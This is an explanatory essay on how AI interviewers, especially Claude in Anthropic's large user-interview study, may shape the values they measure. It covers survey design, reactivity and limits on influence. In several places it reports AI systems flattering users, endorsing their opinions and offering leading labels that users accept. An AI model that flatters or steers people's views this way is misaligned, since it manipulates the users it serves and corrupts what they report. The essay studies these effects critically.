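# How AI research on human values can change the values it measures

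## What happens when an AI studies human values

Research is reflexive when it changes the thing it studies. Research on human values is reflexive because people can hear the questions, read the results and live with what others build on them. AI systems now do this kind of research on a large scale. In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, had Claude interview 80,508 Claude users about what they want from AI and what worries them. The respondents came from 159 countries and spoke 70 languages in the interviews. Anthropic published the results in March 2026 as *What 81,000 people want from AI*. It believed this was the largest qualitative study to date, meaning the largest to collect open-ended rather than multiple-choice answers.

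In this field, a value is a broad goal, such as security, independence, or the welfare of family, that a person considers worth pursuing across many situations. Nearly everyone cares about all of these to some degree, so people differ mostly in their value priorities, meaning how important they consider each goal relative to the others. An attitude is a person's evaluation of one particular object or policy, such as AI tutors in schools.

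Anthropic's study covered both attitudes toward AI and the values behind them. It invited users to answer questions about their vision for AI and the experiences, values and needs that shaped it. Most of what people said was about AI, so the data were largely attitudes and hopes, from which the analysts inferred values such as financial security, learning and human connection. A fifteen-minute conversation could plausibly change what someone thinks of AI without changing how they rank security against independence, so a change in attitude isn't enough to show that a person's values have changed.

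### How the study ran

Claude had a part in nearly every stage, through a tool called Anthropic Interviewer, which is Claude with instructions for conducting interviews.

1. Researchers set the goals. Claude then drafts an interview guide (a strategy and a list of questions), and the researchers refine and finalise it. That is the tool's normal procedure as Anthropic describes it. In an earlier test on 1,250 professionals, the researchers also wrote their hypotheses about each group of respondents into Claude's instructions, as Anthropic (2025) explained when it launched the tool.
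2. Claude interviewed people by text inside the Claude app for ten to fifteen minutes each. It asked everyone a set list of questions and improvised the follow-ups. The central question was what AI would do for the respondent if they could wave a magic wand. Claude then asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision, and after that whether AI could develop in ways that would go against it.
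3. Classifiers that ran on Claude sorted the answers. Each person got a single main category for what they wanted from AI, and as many categories as applied for what they feared. The team also had each transcript rated for its overall sentiment towards AI, from 1 to 7.
4. Claude picked out representative quotations, and staff checked these by hand for details that might identify someone.
5. Anthropic published the percentages, the quotations and a searchable wall of further quotations. In April it published a second analysis of the same interviews, on jobs and productivity.
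6. The findings went to the people who develop Claude. Anthropic stated that the interviews inform how it builds the model, though it gave little detail beyond saying that they had reinforced existing work and raised new questions.

### Three routes from research to values

Research can reach into people's values through the question, through the publication, and through feedback from the results into a system that people consult.

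Questioning or observing people can change them, an effect called reactivity. The sociolinguist William Labov encountered it when recording everyday speech. He wanted to know how people talk when nobody is systematically observing them, but he could only find out by systematically observing them, which tends to make speakers more formal. Linguists call this the observer's paradox. Speakers presumably relax again after the recording, but an interview about values may have a more lasting effect, since a respondent can work out a view while answering and then keep it.

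One pattern in the Anthropic interviews shows how hard this is to judge. Many people began by talking about productivity, but named other priorities when Claude asked what achieving it would enable for them. Someone who first wanted to automate e-mail, for example, might then say they wanted time with family. The analysts took the later answer as the real one, and put 11% of respondents in the category "time freedom". They may well be right, but the transcript would look the same if the respondent had no settled view about e-mail and family, and formed one because Claude kept asking for a deeper reason.

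One respondent saved their interview with Claude and later posted it in full as *anthropic research subject #80,508*. While describing a coding tool, the respondent mentioned always feeling in control. Claude replied that control sounded really important to them. A few exchanges later, Claude described control as "so central to your vision" and asked why AI that overrides instructions felt contrary to that vision. The respondent answered, "If I'm not driving the conversation, why am I in it?" Claude also praised several answers during the interview, calling one "beautifully articulated".

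Perhaps control had been central all along, since the respondent had already volunteered the image of conducting an orchestra. When they reread the transcript three months later, they were surprised at how little their thinking had changed. Their view could have been stable before the interview, or the interview could have helped to fix it in place. This is a single self-published case. A second posted transcript, *[INT.001] Anthropic Research Study*, opens with the same script and magic-wand question, which makes the general format credible but doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. Among the quotations that Anthropic published, the closest to direct testimony comes from a student in Japan, who felt that Claude was the one drawing the line between them and added that "even what I just said doesn't feel like my own opinion". The student was complaining about Claude's influence in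 general, but the words that didn't feel like their own were an answer in the interview.

Anthropic's team considered whether the format had shaped the answers. They noted that asking for hopes first, and then for fears that would counter those hopes, might lead people to dwell on the positive and on tensions between the two. They argued that such an effect should be roughly uniform across subjects, whereas hope and fear about the same subject occurred together between 1.6 and 3.0 times as often as the baseline, depending on the subject. This is decent evidence that the question order does not explain everything, though it doesn't show how much the order does explain. One would expect a uniform effect from a fixed script, but Claude was also improvising and could press harder on some subjects than on others.

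Two research instruments, meaning the questions, the interviewer and the coding of answers, can produce very different figures even when nobody's values have changed. In the Claude interviews, 22% of respondents raised a concern about jobs and the economy. Over roughly the same period, the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans online for Anthropic (2026), showing them a list of 20 possible harms, and 64% were at least somewhat worried about job loss. The interviews covered Claude users worldwide and the survey covered the American public, but that difference probably isn't the whole explanation. The interview figure was still only about 25% among North Americans, and the survey figure was still 54% among Americans who use AI at work every day. A list reminds people of worries they wouldn't have raised themselves, and it takes little concern to count as "somewhat worried".

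Publishing a study's findings can change people who never took part in it. The standard account of the mechanism comes from the sociologist Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which describes an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent, and it fails because enough depositors believe the rumour and withdraw their money. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false definition of a situation that evokes new behaviour, which makes the definition come true. He contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists several names the idea has since acquired, including Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect".

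Merton also remarked that the prophet will point to what happened as proof of having been right from the start. Similarly, if a report that most people prize some goal leads its readers to prize it too, a second survey will seem to confirm the first. In a footnote, Merton described the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that prevents it from coming true. Readers who learn that most people welcome AI might join the majority or react against it. Unlike Merton's rumour, a survey finding can be accurate when it is published and still change people's views afterwards.

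News outlets repeated Anthropic's findings, sometimes without their qualifications. ZDNet Korea's *8만 명이 AI에게 원하는 것은 더 나은 삶이었다* (2026) reported the percentages for each category to Korean readers. The Next Web's headline was *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*, although the respondents were active Claude users who had chosen to take part. In its own report, Anthropic wrote that 67% of people globally view AI positively, and cautioned about early adopters only a few paragraphs later. Anthropic also tells participants that it may e-mail them the published findings. These examples show how the findings can reach people, but whether they change what people think is normal, and by how much, needs separate evidence.

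Feedback is the slowest way for research to change the values it measures. Suppose a company concludes from interviews that its users value independence, so it trains its assistant to encourage people to work things out for themselves. Some users follow the advice, come to value independence more, and say so in the next round of interviews. The company now has stronger evidence for its original conclusion, partly because its own assistant changed what those users value.

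When Anthropic launched the interviewer, it said one aim was to create a "feedback loop" between people's experience of AI and AI development, so that AI systems would reflect public perspectives and needs. That is a reasonable goal for a company. The clearest documented example comes from a different project, which used chat records instead of interviews. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations, kept about 639,000 from distinct users, and found that roughly 6% of these sought guidance on what the person should do in their own life. Claude was sycophantic (too ready to agree or to praise) in 25% of the conversations about relationships, compared with 9% for guidance in general. The researchers turned the patterns behind this into synthetic training scenarios for two newer models. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, then had half its predecessor's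 rate of sycophancy in relationship guidance.

Research therefore does affect the advice people receive, although the researchers could not isolate how much of the improvement came from the new training data. The effect of that advice on people's values remains unmeasured. Anthropic acknowledged that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind and suggested follow-up interviews to find out, which Claude would presumably also conduct.

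### What is new when one AI does the work

Pollsters, census takers and market researchers have used all three routes for decades, mostly without meaning to. An AI concentrates them. In a conventional study, one person asks the questions, another codes the answers, and neither later advises the respondent about a job or a marriage. In Anthropic's study, the same family of models asked the questions and coded the answers, and respondents could go back to it for advice as soon as the interview ended. The person who posted the first transcript found the interview no different from an ordinary chat with Claude.

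An AI interpreting people's answers may infer things they did not state directly. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Claude inferred people's occupations, career stages and fears for their own jobs from passing remarks, because many of these things had not been asked about directly. The researchers warned that the inferences could be wrong. If a model tends to interpret answers as expressing a certain concern, it can ask about that concern in its follow-up question and then classify the reply as expressing it too.

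Anthropic's study was open for one week and collected 80,508 interviews of ten to fifteen minutes each, or about 13,000 to 20,000 hours of conversation. That would have taken about 335 to 500 human interviewers working forty hours each. Their habits would have differed, and some of their errors would have offset each other, whereas an error shared by every interview does not shrink as the sample grows. Uniformity also helps researchers, who can rewrite the instructions of a single AI interviewer and run it again, which they can't do with 400 people. Although 80,508 people are a tiny fraction of humanity, Anthropic invited holders of Free, Pro and Max accounts at least two weeks old. A study like this can put its questions to most of a population at once, while a survey of a few thousand people would reach almost no one in it.

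### No test of the interview's own effect

Anthropic designed the study to describe what users hoped for and feared, not to test whether taking part changed them. It sent the invitation widely and analyzed a single round of interviews, so the data contain no answers from before the interview and no randomly chosen group that was not interviewed. A researcher would need at least one of these, preferably the randomly chosen group, to begin separating the effect of the interview from the views people brought to it.

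The earlier test on 1,250 professionals had the same gap. Anthropic listed as a limitation that participants knew an AI was interviewing them about AI, which could have changed their answers. Nearly all participants (97%) felt that the conversation had captured their thoughts well, but someone who had adopted a thought from the interviewer during the conversation would probably say the same.

Later work has measured the same people repeatedly. For sessions from 23 March 2026 onwards, Anthropic tells participants that it may analyse their answers across several studies to see how their perspectives change. A follow-up on well-being, which Anthropic published in December 2026, surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September. News' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026) reports that life satisfaction, relationships and self-knowledge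 held steady, while people's average rating of their own capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. Anthropic found no sign that changes in Claude use explained the drop, and stressed that an observational study could not establish causation. HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* (2026) reports that the March round included an interview with Claude as well as a questionnaire, and that the study had no comparison group of people who do not use AI. A more useful comparison group for studying reactivity would have been Claude users who filled in the March questionnaire but skipped the interview.

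## Choosing what to measure and what counts as distortion

Whether a change in someone's answers counts as distortion depends on the target, which is the exact quantity the researchers want to estimate. Suppose a respondent ranks career above family on a questionnaire, then reverses the ranking after fifteen minutes with an AI interviewer. A researcher who wants to describe what the public thinks today should treat the interview as a source of error. A researcher who wants to know what people think after considering the matter might instead regard the first answer as the error. Because the same data allow both readings, it matters that researchers name the target before they see the results.

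V(0) denotes the values a person would report if nobody interviewed them, and V(q) denotes the values they would report after interview q. The effect of the interview on the report is V(q) − V(0). People can't report anything unless someone asks, so V(0) needs a practical definition, such as the person's answers to a short standard questionnaire without an interview. V(q) then comes from the same questionnaire, completed after the interview. No one can both have the interview and not have it, so researchers can only estimate the difference, usually as an average across groups of people.

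### Misreporting a value and changing it

V(q) can differ from V(0) because the interview changed what people care about, or because it changed how accurately they report it. If H is how important a value really is to someone, and E is the error in their report, then:

V(q) − V(0) = [H(q) − H(0)] + [E(q) − E(0)]

The first bracket is the change in the value and the second is the change in misreporting. Suppose someone accurately rates independence at 5 out of 7. An AI interviewer then praises their self-reliance, and afterwards they rate independence at 6. They may care about independence more than before, or they may care exactly as much and want to stay consistent with what they told the interviewer. The questionnaire shows a 6 in both cases. Asking again weeks later, in private, helps somewhat, because a rating that someone adjusted out of politeness should return to its earlier level,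 but so would one that reflected a real, short-lived change of mind.

People's reports of a value can change when the value itself has not. *Personal values in adolescence and their associations with metabolic biomarkers in adulthood*, a Japanese study, asked people to rate how important various values had been to them at the age of 15 or 16. To check the questions, it compared answers that people gave a month apart. For most items the correlation was between .56 and .73, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. For "cherishing familiar people" it was only .37. People were rating a period that was already past, so the shifts came from memory or reporting. The low figure may partly reflect that most people rate close relationships highly, which leaves little variation for a correlation to detect. Even so, it is a reason for caution when a study relies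 on whether someone mentions their family.

### Values as stable facts

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz described ten basic values, including security, achievement and benevolence (care for the people one is close to). He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Achievement is opposite benevolence, for example, because pursuing personal success often gets in the way of looking after others. If a person's priorities among these values are a lasting fact about them, the researcher's job is to measure those priorities, H(0), without changing them. V(0) is the best available estimate of H(0).

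Long-term surveys give this view good support, even though the correlations they report are modest. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* followed adults from 2008 to 2020 and found an average correlation of about .53 between neighbouring rounds. The correlation was nearly the same whether the rounds were one year apart (.53 and .55) or three years apart (about .53). If people's priorities were changing quickly, the longer gaps should have produced clearly lower correlations, so much of the shortfall from 1 looks like noise in the reports.

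The correlation over the whole twelve years was .44. If nobody's priorities changed within a single year, the one-year correlation of about .54 measures how reliable the questions are, and dividing .44 by .54 gives a correlation of roughly .82 between what people really valued in 2008 and in 2020. This estimate is on the high side, since some people surely did change within a year, but it suggests a lot of continuity.

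Age also seems to affect how stable values are. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* uses German panel data on respondents who were 21 on average in 1990. For conservation, Schwartz's group of values around security, conformity and tradition, the correlation between successive rounds rose from .46 to .72 by the time respondents were in their mid to late 40s. An interview might therefore have more effect on a student than on the student's parents.

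Correlations like these only track people's positions relative to one another. If something made everyone value security a little more, the correlations would stay the same, so they cannot rule out a shift that a single AI interviewer might cause across a whole population.

### Values that people construct when asked

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles, one with a high chance of a small win and one with a low chance of a larger win. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. If they had a settled ranking, choosing and pricing should both have revealed it. Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it, and that the method of asking affects which features they weigh most. Kanwal and Tran (2026) review this research in *Constructive Alignment* and conclude that elicitation "is itself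 an intervention in preference formation".

The political scientist John Zaller gave a related account of survey answers, in which people hold many considerations on most issues, some of them conflicting, and answer from whichever come to mind most easily. Someone asked about immigration after talking about their grandparents' arrival may draw on different thoughts than someone asked after talking about rents. If Zaller is right, many questions have no single H(0) behind them. V(0) is then the answer from one instrument among many and has no special authority, and an honest study would report the range of answers people give under different questions.

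Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, apply Zaller's account to AI interviewers. They argue that researchers have no clear way to tell whether a quick answer or an answer given after an AI interview is the "true" attitude. In their experiment, people who answered a fixed question and then explained themselves to an AI gave more extreme answers when asked the question again.

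Gambles and tariffs are much narrower than values, however, so people may not rank security against independence as loosely as they price a bet. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which making a choice changed people's preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. The long-term surveys would also be hard to explain if people made up their values from scratch each time. A defender of the constructed view can reply that people draw different samples from a fairly stable stock of considerations. This seems right to me about attitudes, and it probably holds for value priorities whenever two of them are close in importance.

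### Values after reflection

The political philosopher Robert Goodin used the phrase "deliberation within" for weighing reasons and imagining other points of view in one's own head. Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury in Australia and found that the jurors' views changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion that followed. If private reflection can change views this much, a good interview might change them too by prompting some of that reflection.

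James Fishkin's deliberative polling makes reflection part of the measurement. Researchers survey a random sample of the public, then bring the participants together, typically for a weekend. The participants read briefing materials that set out competing arguments, discuss them in small groups with trained moderators, and question experts who disagree. At the end they answer the original questions again. Fishkin wants to learn what the public would think if it had a good opportunity to consider the issue. The final answers are what he is trying to measure, so he treats the difference between V(q) and V(0) as a finding, while a researcher trying to record current values would call it bias.

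This view is attractive because most people trust their considered judgments more than their first reactions. But someone has to decide which arguments go into the briefing and when people have reflected enough, and different decisions could lead to different final answers. The results also describe a hypothetical public, since almost nobody outside the room has spent a weekend on the subject. Answers from an AI interview have a weaker claim to be considered judgments than those from a deliberative poll, because a respondent who talks only to Claude doesn't hear from opposing experts or meet people who disagree.

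### The wish to automate e-mail

The three views differ on how to interpret a follow-up question in Anthropic's study. Some people first said they wanted to automate e-mail, then answered the follow-up by saying they wanted time with family, which the analysts took as the real wish.

If values are stable, the two answers don't conflict. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. Automating e-mail is a practical goal and care for family is a value, so the follow-up would have moved the conversation from a means to an end that the person already had. This is plausible because nearly everyone cares about their family, but for the same reason, mentioning family reveals little about priorities. The respondent may still rank achievement higher and spend the hours they save on more work.

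If people construct their answers, the wording of follow-up questions matters a great deal. In two transcripts that participants posted, Claude's follow-ups implied that something bigger lay behind the first answer. In *My interview with the Claude AI Interviewer*, Claude asked @austegard.com what an AI "co-brain" would make possible "beyond just having better memory or organization", and what larger hope lay behind it. In *anthropic research subject #80,508*, it asked the respondent what handing over research and planning would "free you up to actually do".

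Claude went further with the visual-effects artist whose transcript appears under the heading *Interview with Claude* (2025). The artist answered the question about a larger hope with more practical details, such as groceries and an up-to-date calendar. Claude then suggested that "the deeper goal" was to free up mental bandwidth for work that mattered, and asked whether that sounded right. The artist replied "Yeah" and went on to describe living with ADHD. The artist might never have described the goal that way without Claude's suggestion. But none of these three people named family as what they wanted more time for, so the follow-up doesn't seem to push everyone towards the same answer. Three unverified transcripts from people who chose to publish them are weak evidence either way.

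The follow-up also mattered for the published figures, because each person was counted in only one main category of hope. "Professional excellence" accounted for 18.8% of respondents and "time freedom" for 11.1%, while half of all respondents mentioned saving time as a benefit somewhere in the interview. If Claude had asked the people in "time freedom" what they would do with an extra hour at work, some could plausibly have ended up in "professional excellence".

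On the reflective view, the later answer is better if the person noticed a connection they had missed and would still give that answer after considering the alternatives. An interviewer could have tested this by raising the competing possibility, that the person wanted to do their job better, and asking again a few weeks later.

Most likely, people already cared about their families before the interview, and Claude's question prompted some of them to connect this with their e-mail. Anthropic therefore had good grounds to report that many people link productivity to life outside work when asked for a deeper hope. Showing that family was what they had really wanted from the start would require evidence from outside the conversation.

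### When a change is acceptable

A researcher who wants reflective answers still has to tell reflection from manipulation. The distinction also matters to a researcher who wants V(0), because respondents keep any change after the study ends. There are at least four tests for whether a change is acceptable, and each has a serious objection.

One test is whether the person knows about the influence. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. An interviewer that steers people without telling them takes that choice away. In the posted transcripts, Claude introduced itself as an AI and explained that the answers would help shape how Anthropic thinks about AI, but did not mention that its questions might shape the answers. The test is imperfect because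 a warning doesn't remove the effect, since people can recognise a leading question and still follow it. People also pick up values from parents and novels without noticing, and are often glad to have them.

Another test is whether the person would endorse the change, but an influence can also lead the person to endorse it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the AI might distort people's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Some users later regretted sending messages that the AI had drafted, writing things like "it wasn't me". Researchers should therefore ask for endorsement after a delay, though even then the answer comes from someone the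 influence has changed.

One could require approval from every version of the person, before and after their values change. Kanwal and Tran discuss such a rule by Micah Carroll and colleagues, which accepts an AI's behaviour only if it is at least as good as inaction according to all the preferences in question. Inaction, which for an interview study would mean cancelling the interviews, always passes, and Kanwal and Tran think the rule would often recommend it.

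Reversibility is a more practical requirement, because it limits the damage if the researchers have misjudged the other tests. A respondent who decides during an interview that independence matters most can reconsider the next day, but not so easily after leaving a job or a marriage over it. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that effects can compound when people act on distorted values and end up in circumstances that reflect the distortion. Yet some good changes are hard to reverse. Someone who comes to care about animals after learning how farms treat them can't easily forget what they learned, and few people would call that a flaw in the change.

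The last test is whether a different interviewer could have led the person just as easily to the opposite view. Sharma and colleagues describe someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might pressure this person into putting economic needs above the environment, or the reverse. If both attempts would succeed equally well, the outcome depends on which way the AI pushed and reveals little about the person's own reasons. Researchers can check this by randomly assigning people to interviews that lean in opposite directions. However, the test is too strict for people who are evenly torn, since good arguments on either side might move them. It is also too lenient towards influence that works in only one direction, such as frightening people into valuing security.

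*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that requirements like these should become stricter as an AI's power over preferences grows. Its list includes disclosure, reflective endorsement, reversibility and contestability (people's ability to challenge the influence). It also calls for independent measures of well-being, because how much people use a system doesn't prove that it benefits them if the system can change what they want.

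### Putting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran turn some of these ideas into formal limits on an AI system. They treat a person's preferences as a state, θ, that changes over time in response to the AI's actions and to the design of the interaction, including how it frames options and asks questions. The AI may try to improve the person's well-being, but only within five constraints:

- It should not build up conflict between the layers of a person's preferences.
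- The person, looking back at the end, should not judge that a readily available alternative would have been better.
- It should not shift preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not increase the factual errors on which the preferences depend.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should favour keeping their options open.

The third constraint is the most useful for measurement. It compares the AI's policy π with a baseline policy π₀, using some measure of distance d:

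Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀])

E is the expected value. Δ(t) must stay below a maximum at every step, and its sum over time must stay within a separate limit. If π is interview q and π₀ is no interview, this is close to the average gap between V(q) and V(0), provided that people report their values accurately. A research team could set the largest shift it would tolerate, run a pilot, and rewrite the interview if the measured shift was larger.

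Kanwal and Tran have proposed this but not tested it experimentally. They leave open the distance measure, the size of the limits and the baseline. The baseline matters most. They suggest that an educational AI might be compared with a human tutor, and a research team could likewise compare Claude with a human interviewer. Claude would then pass if it changed people's values no more than the interviewer did, even if both changed them a lot.

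Averages can also hide change. Suppose an interview raises the scores of half the respondents by one point on a seven-point scale and lowers the scores of the other half by one point. The average stays the same even though every score has changed. A team that checked only averages could therefore miss the kind of polarisation that Austin and colleagues found.

Kanwal and Tran also concede that a baseline of no intervention works badly when people's existing preferences reflect harms such as discrimination or addiction. Someone who has faced discrimination for years may have learned to give their own ambitions low priority. A study of current values should record that priority as it stands, even if the person would be better off questioning it.

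## Writing questions for an AI interviewer

Once a research team has decided whether to measure people's current values or their considered ones, it has to write questions. Survey researchers often use a four-stage model of how people answer, which Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski set out in *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000). The respondent works out what the question means (comprehension), recalls relevant experiences and feelings (retrieval), combines them into a view (judgment), then fits that view to the available answers and decides whether to share it (response). People skip stages or return to earlier ones, but the model helps a question writer find where an answer went wrong.

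### How a question acts at each stage

Wording mostly affects how people understand a question. If a survey asks how important independence is, one person may think of running a business and another of managing without a carer in old age, so their ratings measure different things. Small differences in wording can matter too. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues' *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) asked one group for their main source of "news about politics and government" and the others for their main source of "news". Someone who watches local television for the weather and reads a newspaper for politics could truthfully answer the two questions differently. Questions that begin "Don't you agree" are worse, because a "yes" doesn't always mean agreement, as *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

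Question order affects answers mostly by changing what people can easily recall. A person who has just described losing a job will find it easier to think of reasons to value security than reasons to value adventure. Answer options can have the same effect. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Conversational Interviewing* that a list of answers can bring up ideas respondents had not been thinking about, and so distort the opinions the survey is meant to measure. YouGov's list of harms probably did this by including job loss.

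At the judgment stage, the form of the question affects how people weigh what they have recalled. Respondents who rate each value separately can call them all very important, whereas a ranking makes them choose, as a study of value priorities requires. A follow-up that asks for reasons can also change the judgment, because people who look for support for their first answer may become surer of it. This is one possible explanation for the more extreme answers that Austin and colleagues found after AI interviews.

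When choosing an answer, people may lean towards the first options in a list they read, or the last in a list they hear. They may soften an answer that makes them look bad, or do only enough work to reach the next question, which survey researchers call satisficing. A presentation at the Royal Statistical Society (2025) listed these habits among the reasons the same question gets different answers on paper, by phone and in person. Some respondents also show acquiescence, which the psychologist Jon Krosnick defined as "the tendency to endorse any assertion made in a question, regardless of its content". One explanation is that people don't like to contradict whoever they see as the authority behind the questionnaire.

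### What an adaptive interviewer adds

A team can check a questionnaire for these problems before anyone answers it, because the questions are already written. But an AI interviewer writes many of its questions during the conversation. It also picks which remark to pursue, restates what the person said, sometimes agrees, and may offer a label for the person's view.

Suppose an interviewer asks someone about their current job, and the person answers, "The hours are regular, though I miss running my own shop." A neutral follow-up would be "How do you weigh those two things?" A leading one would be "It sounds like security matters more to you than independence. Is that right?"

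| Stage | After the neutral follow-up | After the leading follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | "Regular hours" keeps the meaning it had for the respondent | The interviewer has turned "regular hours" into "security" |
| Retrieval | The respondent remembers that their daughter finishes school at three | The respondent remembers the months when the shop lost money |
| Judgment | They compare time with their daughter against the shop | They compare security against independence |
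| Response | They have to describe the choice in their own words | They can just say "yes" |
| Recorded value | Family | Security |

The same person is counted under family in one version of the study and under security in the other, and neither transcript looks obviously wrong. Even the neutral question has some influence, because it presents the job as a trade-off. "Tell me more about the shop" doesn't suggest an answer, but an interviewer that always asked about the shop would collect many more statements about independence.

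In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI interviewer behaves without much tuning. They had an OpenAI voice model interview 15 students about AI tools and classified all 428 of its turns. The model restated the content of an answer in 7.0% of turns and asked for an example or more detail in only 4.9%. Although instructed to ask one question at a time, it asked at least two in 28.7% of the turns that contained a question. Respondents often answered only the first.

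The model also tended to agree with people. One student suggested that companies might train new employees with AI simulations. The model called this and another idea "great examples", and added that AI could speed up learning and improve accuracy, neither of which the student had said. Zhang and colleagues distinguish praise for a contribution, which keeps people talking, from endorsement of an opinion, which gives the respondent a position. The model often did both in one turn. This student readily described downsides when the model asked about them, so the endorsement doesn't seem to have had much effect, but the study could not test that.

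### When people accept the AI's label

The best evidence on suggested labels comes from an experiment by Barari and colleagues at the research organisation NORC, published in *Survey Research Methods* in August 2026. They ran it in July 2024 with about 1,800 American adults from an online panel, using a chatbot based on a version of GPT-3, which was already an old model. They randomly assigned people to a survey without follow-ups, one in which the chatbot asked for more detail, or one in which it put each answer into a category and asked whether that was correct. The questions were about the country's most important problem, the economy, news sources and occupation, so they covered opinions and facts but not values.

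Respondents said "yes" to 92% to 96% of the suggested categories, depending on the question. Human coders then categorised a sample of 100 answers to each question, and a majority of the coders agreed with only 61% to 91% of the chatbot's categories. When the question was about people's reasons for their view of the economy, respondents rejected about 4% of the categories and the coders rejected 33%. If the coders were right, a third of those categories described something that wasn't in the answer, and respondents accepted most of them. The coders also chose "none of the above" for 10% to 40% of answers, while respondents chose it less than 5% of the time.

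Barari and colleagues reasonably attribute the gap to acquiescence. But the coders had only the text, while respondents knew what they had meant, so some of the answers that look like acquiescence were surely correct. The damage to the overall results also seems limited. People who rejected a category often picked a similar one, and the mix of categories was close to the mix in the other versions of the survey, with correlations between .75 and .88. Confusing inflation with jobs is a fairly small error in a study of economic worries, but confusing family with security would be a large one in a study of values. Researchers would need a later measurement to learn whether an accepted label stays with respondents after the interview.

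When the chatbot asked for more detail, people's opinions became more specific and better explained. But the extra text mostly resembled what other respondents were already saying, and the average interview took six minutes instead of three. The chatbot followed up on 96% to 99% of first answers, so it hardly distinguished those that needed a follow-up from those that didn't.

### AI against human interviewers

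Human interviewers also lead people, so an AI interviewer's faults are hard to judge without a human comparison. Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues (2024), in an earlier paper also titled *AI Conversational Interviewing*, randomly assigned university students to be interviewed about politics by either GPT-4 or a fellow student, using the same questionnaire. Research assistants counted an average of 72 guideline breaches per AI interview and 64 per human interview.

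The AI and the students tended to make different breaches. The AI accounted for 88% of the failures to follow up on a surprising or unclear answer and 67% of the cases where an interviewer judged an answer, usually by praising it. The students accounted for 94% of the failures to restate answers and 75% of the cases where an interviewer suggested what to say. Respondents gave the AI longer answers, averaging 52 words compared with 33 for the students, but coders rated the answers about equally good.

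These figures can't establish whether AI or human interviewers are better, because they come from five AI interviews and six human ones, and the human interviewers had received a ten-minute presentation on interviewing. *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) used a harder standard, comparing interviews by an AI with interviews by trained sociologists. A separate team of sociologists graded both sets, and the AI's transcripts scored nearly as well as the experts'. Graders can spot a leading question in a transcript, but they can't tell whether the respondent would have given another interviewer the same answers.

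### Voice against text

In a 2026 study by Wuttke and colleagues, spoken AI interviews about migration produced an average of 609 words per respondent, and typed ones 300. The study randomly assigned 1,039 people in Germany to speak, type, or choose between the two, but the main analysis kept only 571 of them. The researchers couldn't match about a quarter of respondents to their survey answers, because people had to type in an identification number. Dropouts were concentrated among those who had to use voice, and people with a choice overwhelmingly picked text, so the speakers who remained were probably more comfortable than average with talking to a computer. The voice and text systems also used different models and interfaces, so speech alone may not explain the difference in length.

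Longer answers don't contain proportionately more content. *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026) compared 252 interviews conducted by voice, by text, or with a free choice of either. Voice answers had 236% more words than text answers but only 28% more themes. Participants rated their willingness to open up similarly in every version, though 55% preferred text, for comfort and privacy.

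Whether voice or text is better depends partly on the kind of answer a team wants. In the 2024 study by Wuttke and colleagues, people who typed seemed to think before they wrote, while people who spoke developed their thoughts aloud. This gives teams some reason to choose voice for first reactions and text for considered answers. Both modes also have drawbacks. In the later German study, typed answers got steadily shorter after about the tenth exchange, while *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) reports that its AI interviewer sometimes misheard people, especially when they used uncommon words.

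### Are people more candid with machines?

The UK's Skills and Employment Survey has been run face to face since the 1980s, and in 2024 it was also run online. The Irish Times reported in 2026 that 14% of people interviewed face to face said they were dissatisfied with their jobs, compared with 23% online. The face-to-face figure for 2012 was 17%, so a researcher would conclude that dissatisfaction had since fallen by three percentage points if they used the 2024 face-to-face results, or risen by six if they used the online ones.

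*Skills and Employment Survey 2024* (Butt, Jessop and colleagues, 2025) compared the two versions and identified 167 survey items on which people might want to look good or sound positive. On 81% of these, the online respondents were less likely to give the flattering answer, and the difference was statistically significant on 63%. Adjusting for age, education, occupation and other characteristics changed little.

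But this was not an experiment. The online respondents belonged to an existing survey panel, and the overall response rate was about 5% online, compared with 32% face to face. Notable differences also appeared on 49% of the items where the researchers expected the method to have no effect, so the interviewer's presence probably doesn't fully explain the differences.

Experiments give stronger evidence, but for a smaller effect. *Mode effects on survey item measurement*, a review of 90 experimental studies, found that changing the survey method typically shifted answers by less than 0.2 standard deviations. By comparison, the gap between 14% and 23% is about 0.23 standard deviations. Larger shifts were more common on sensitive subjects and when the methods differed in how much an interviewer was involved. *Experimental evidence on the effect of mixed-mode survey designs on item measurement*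 similarly found that people on the web reported poorer health, lower life satisfaction and more money trouble than people interviewed in person or by video.

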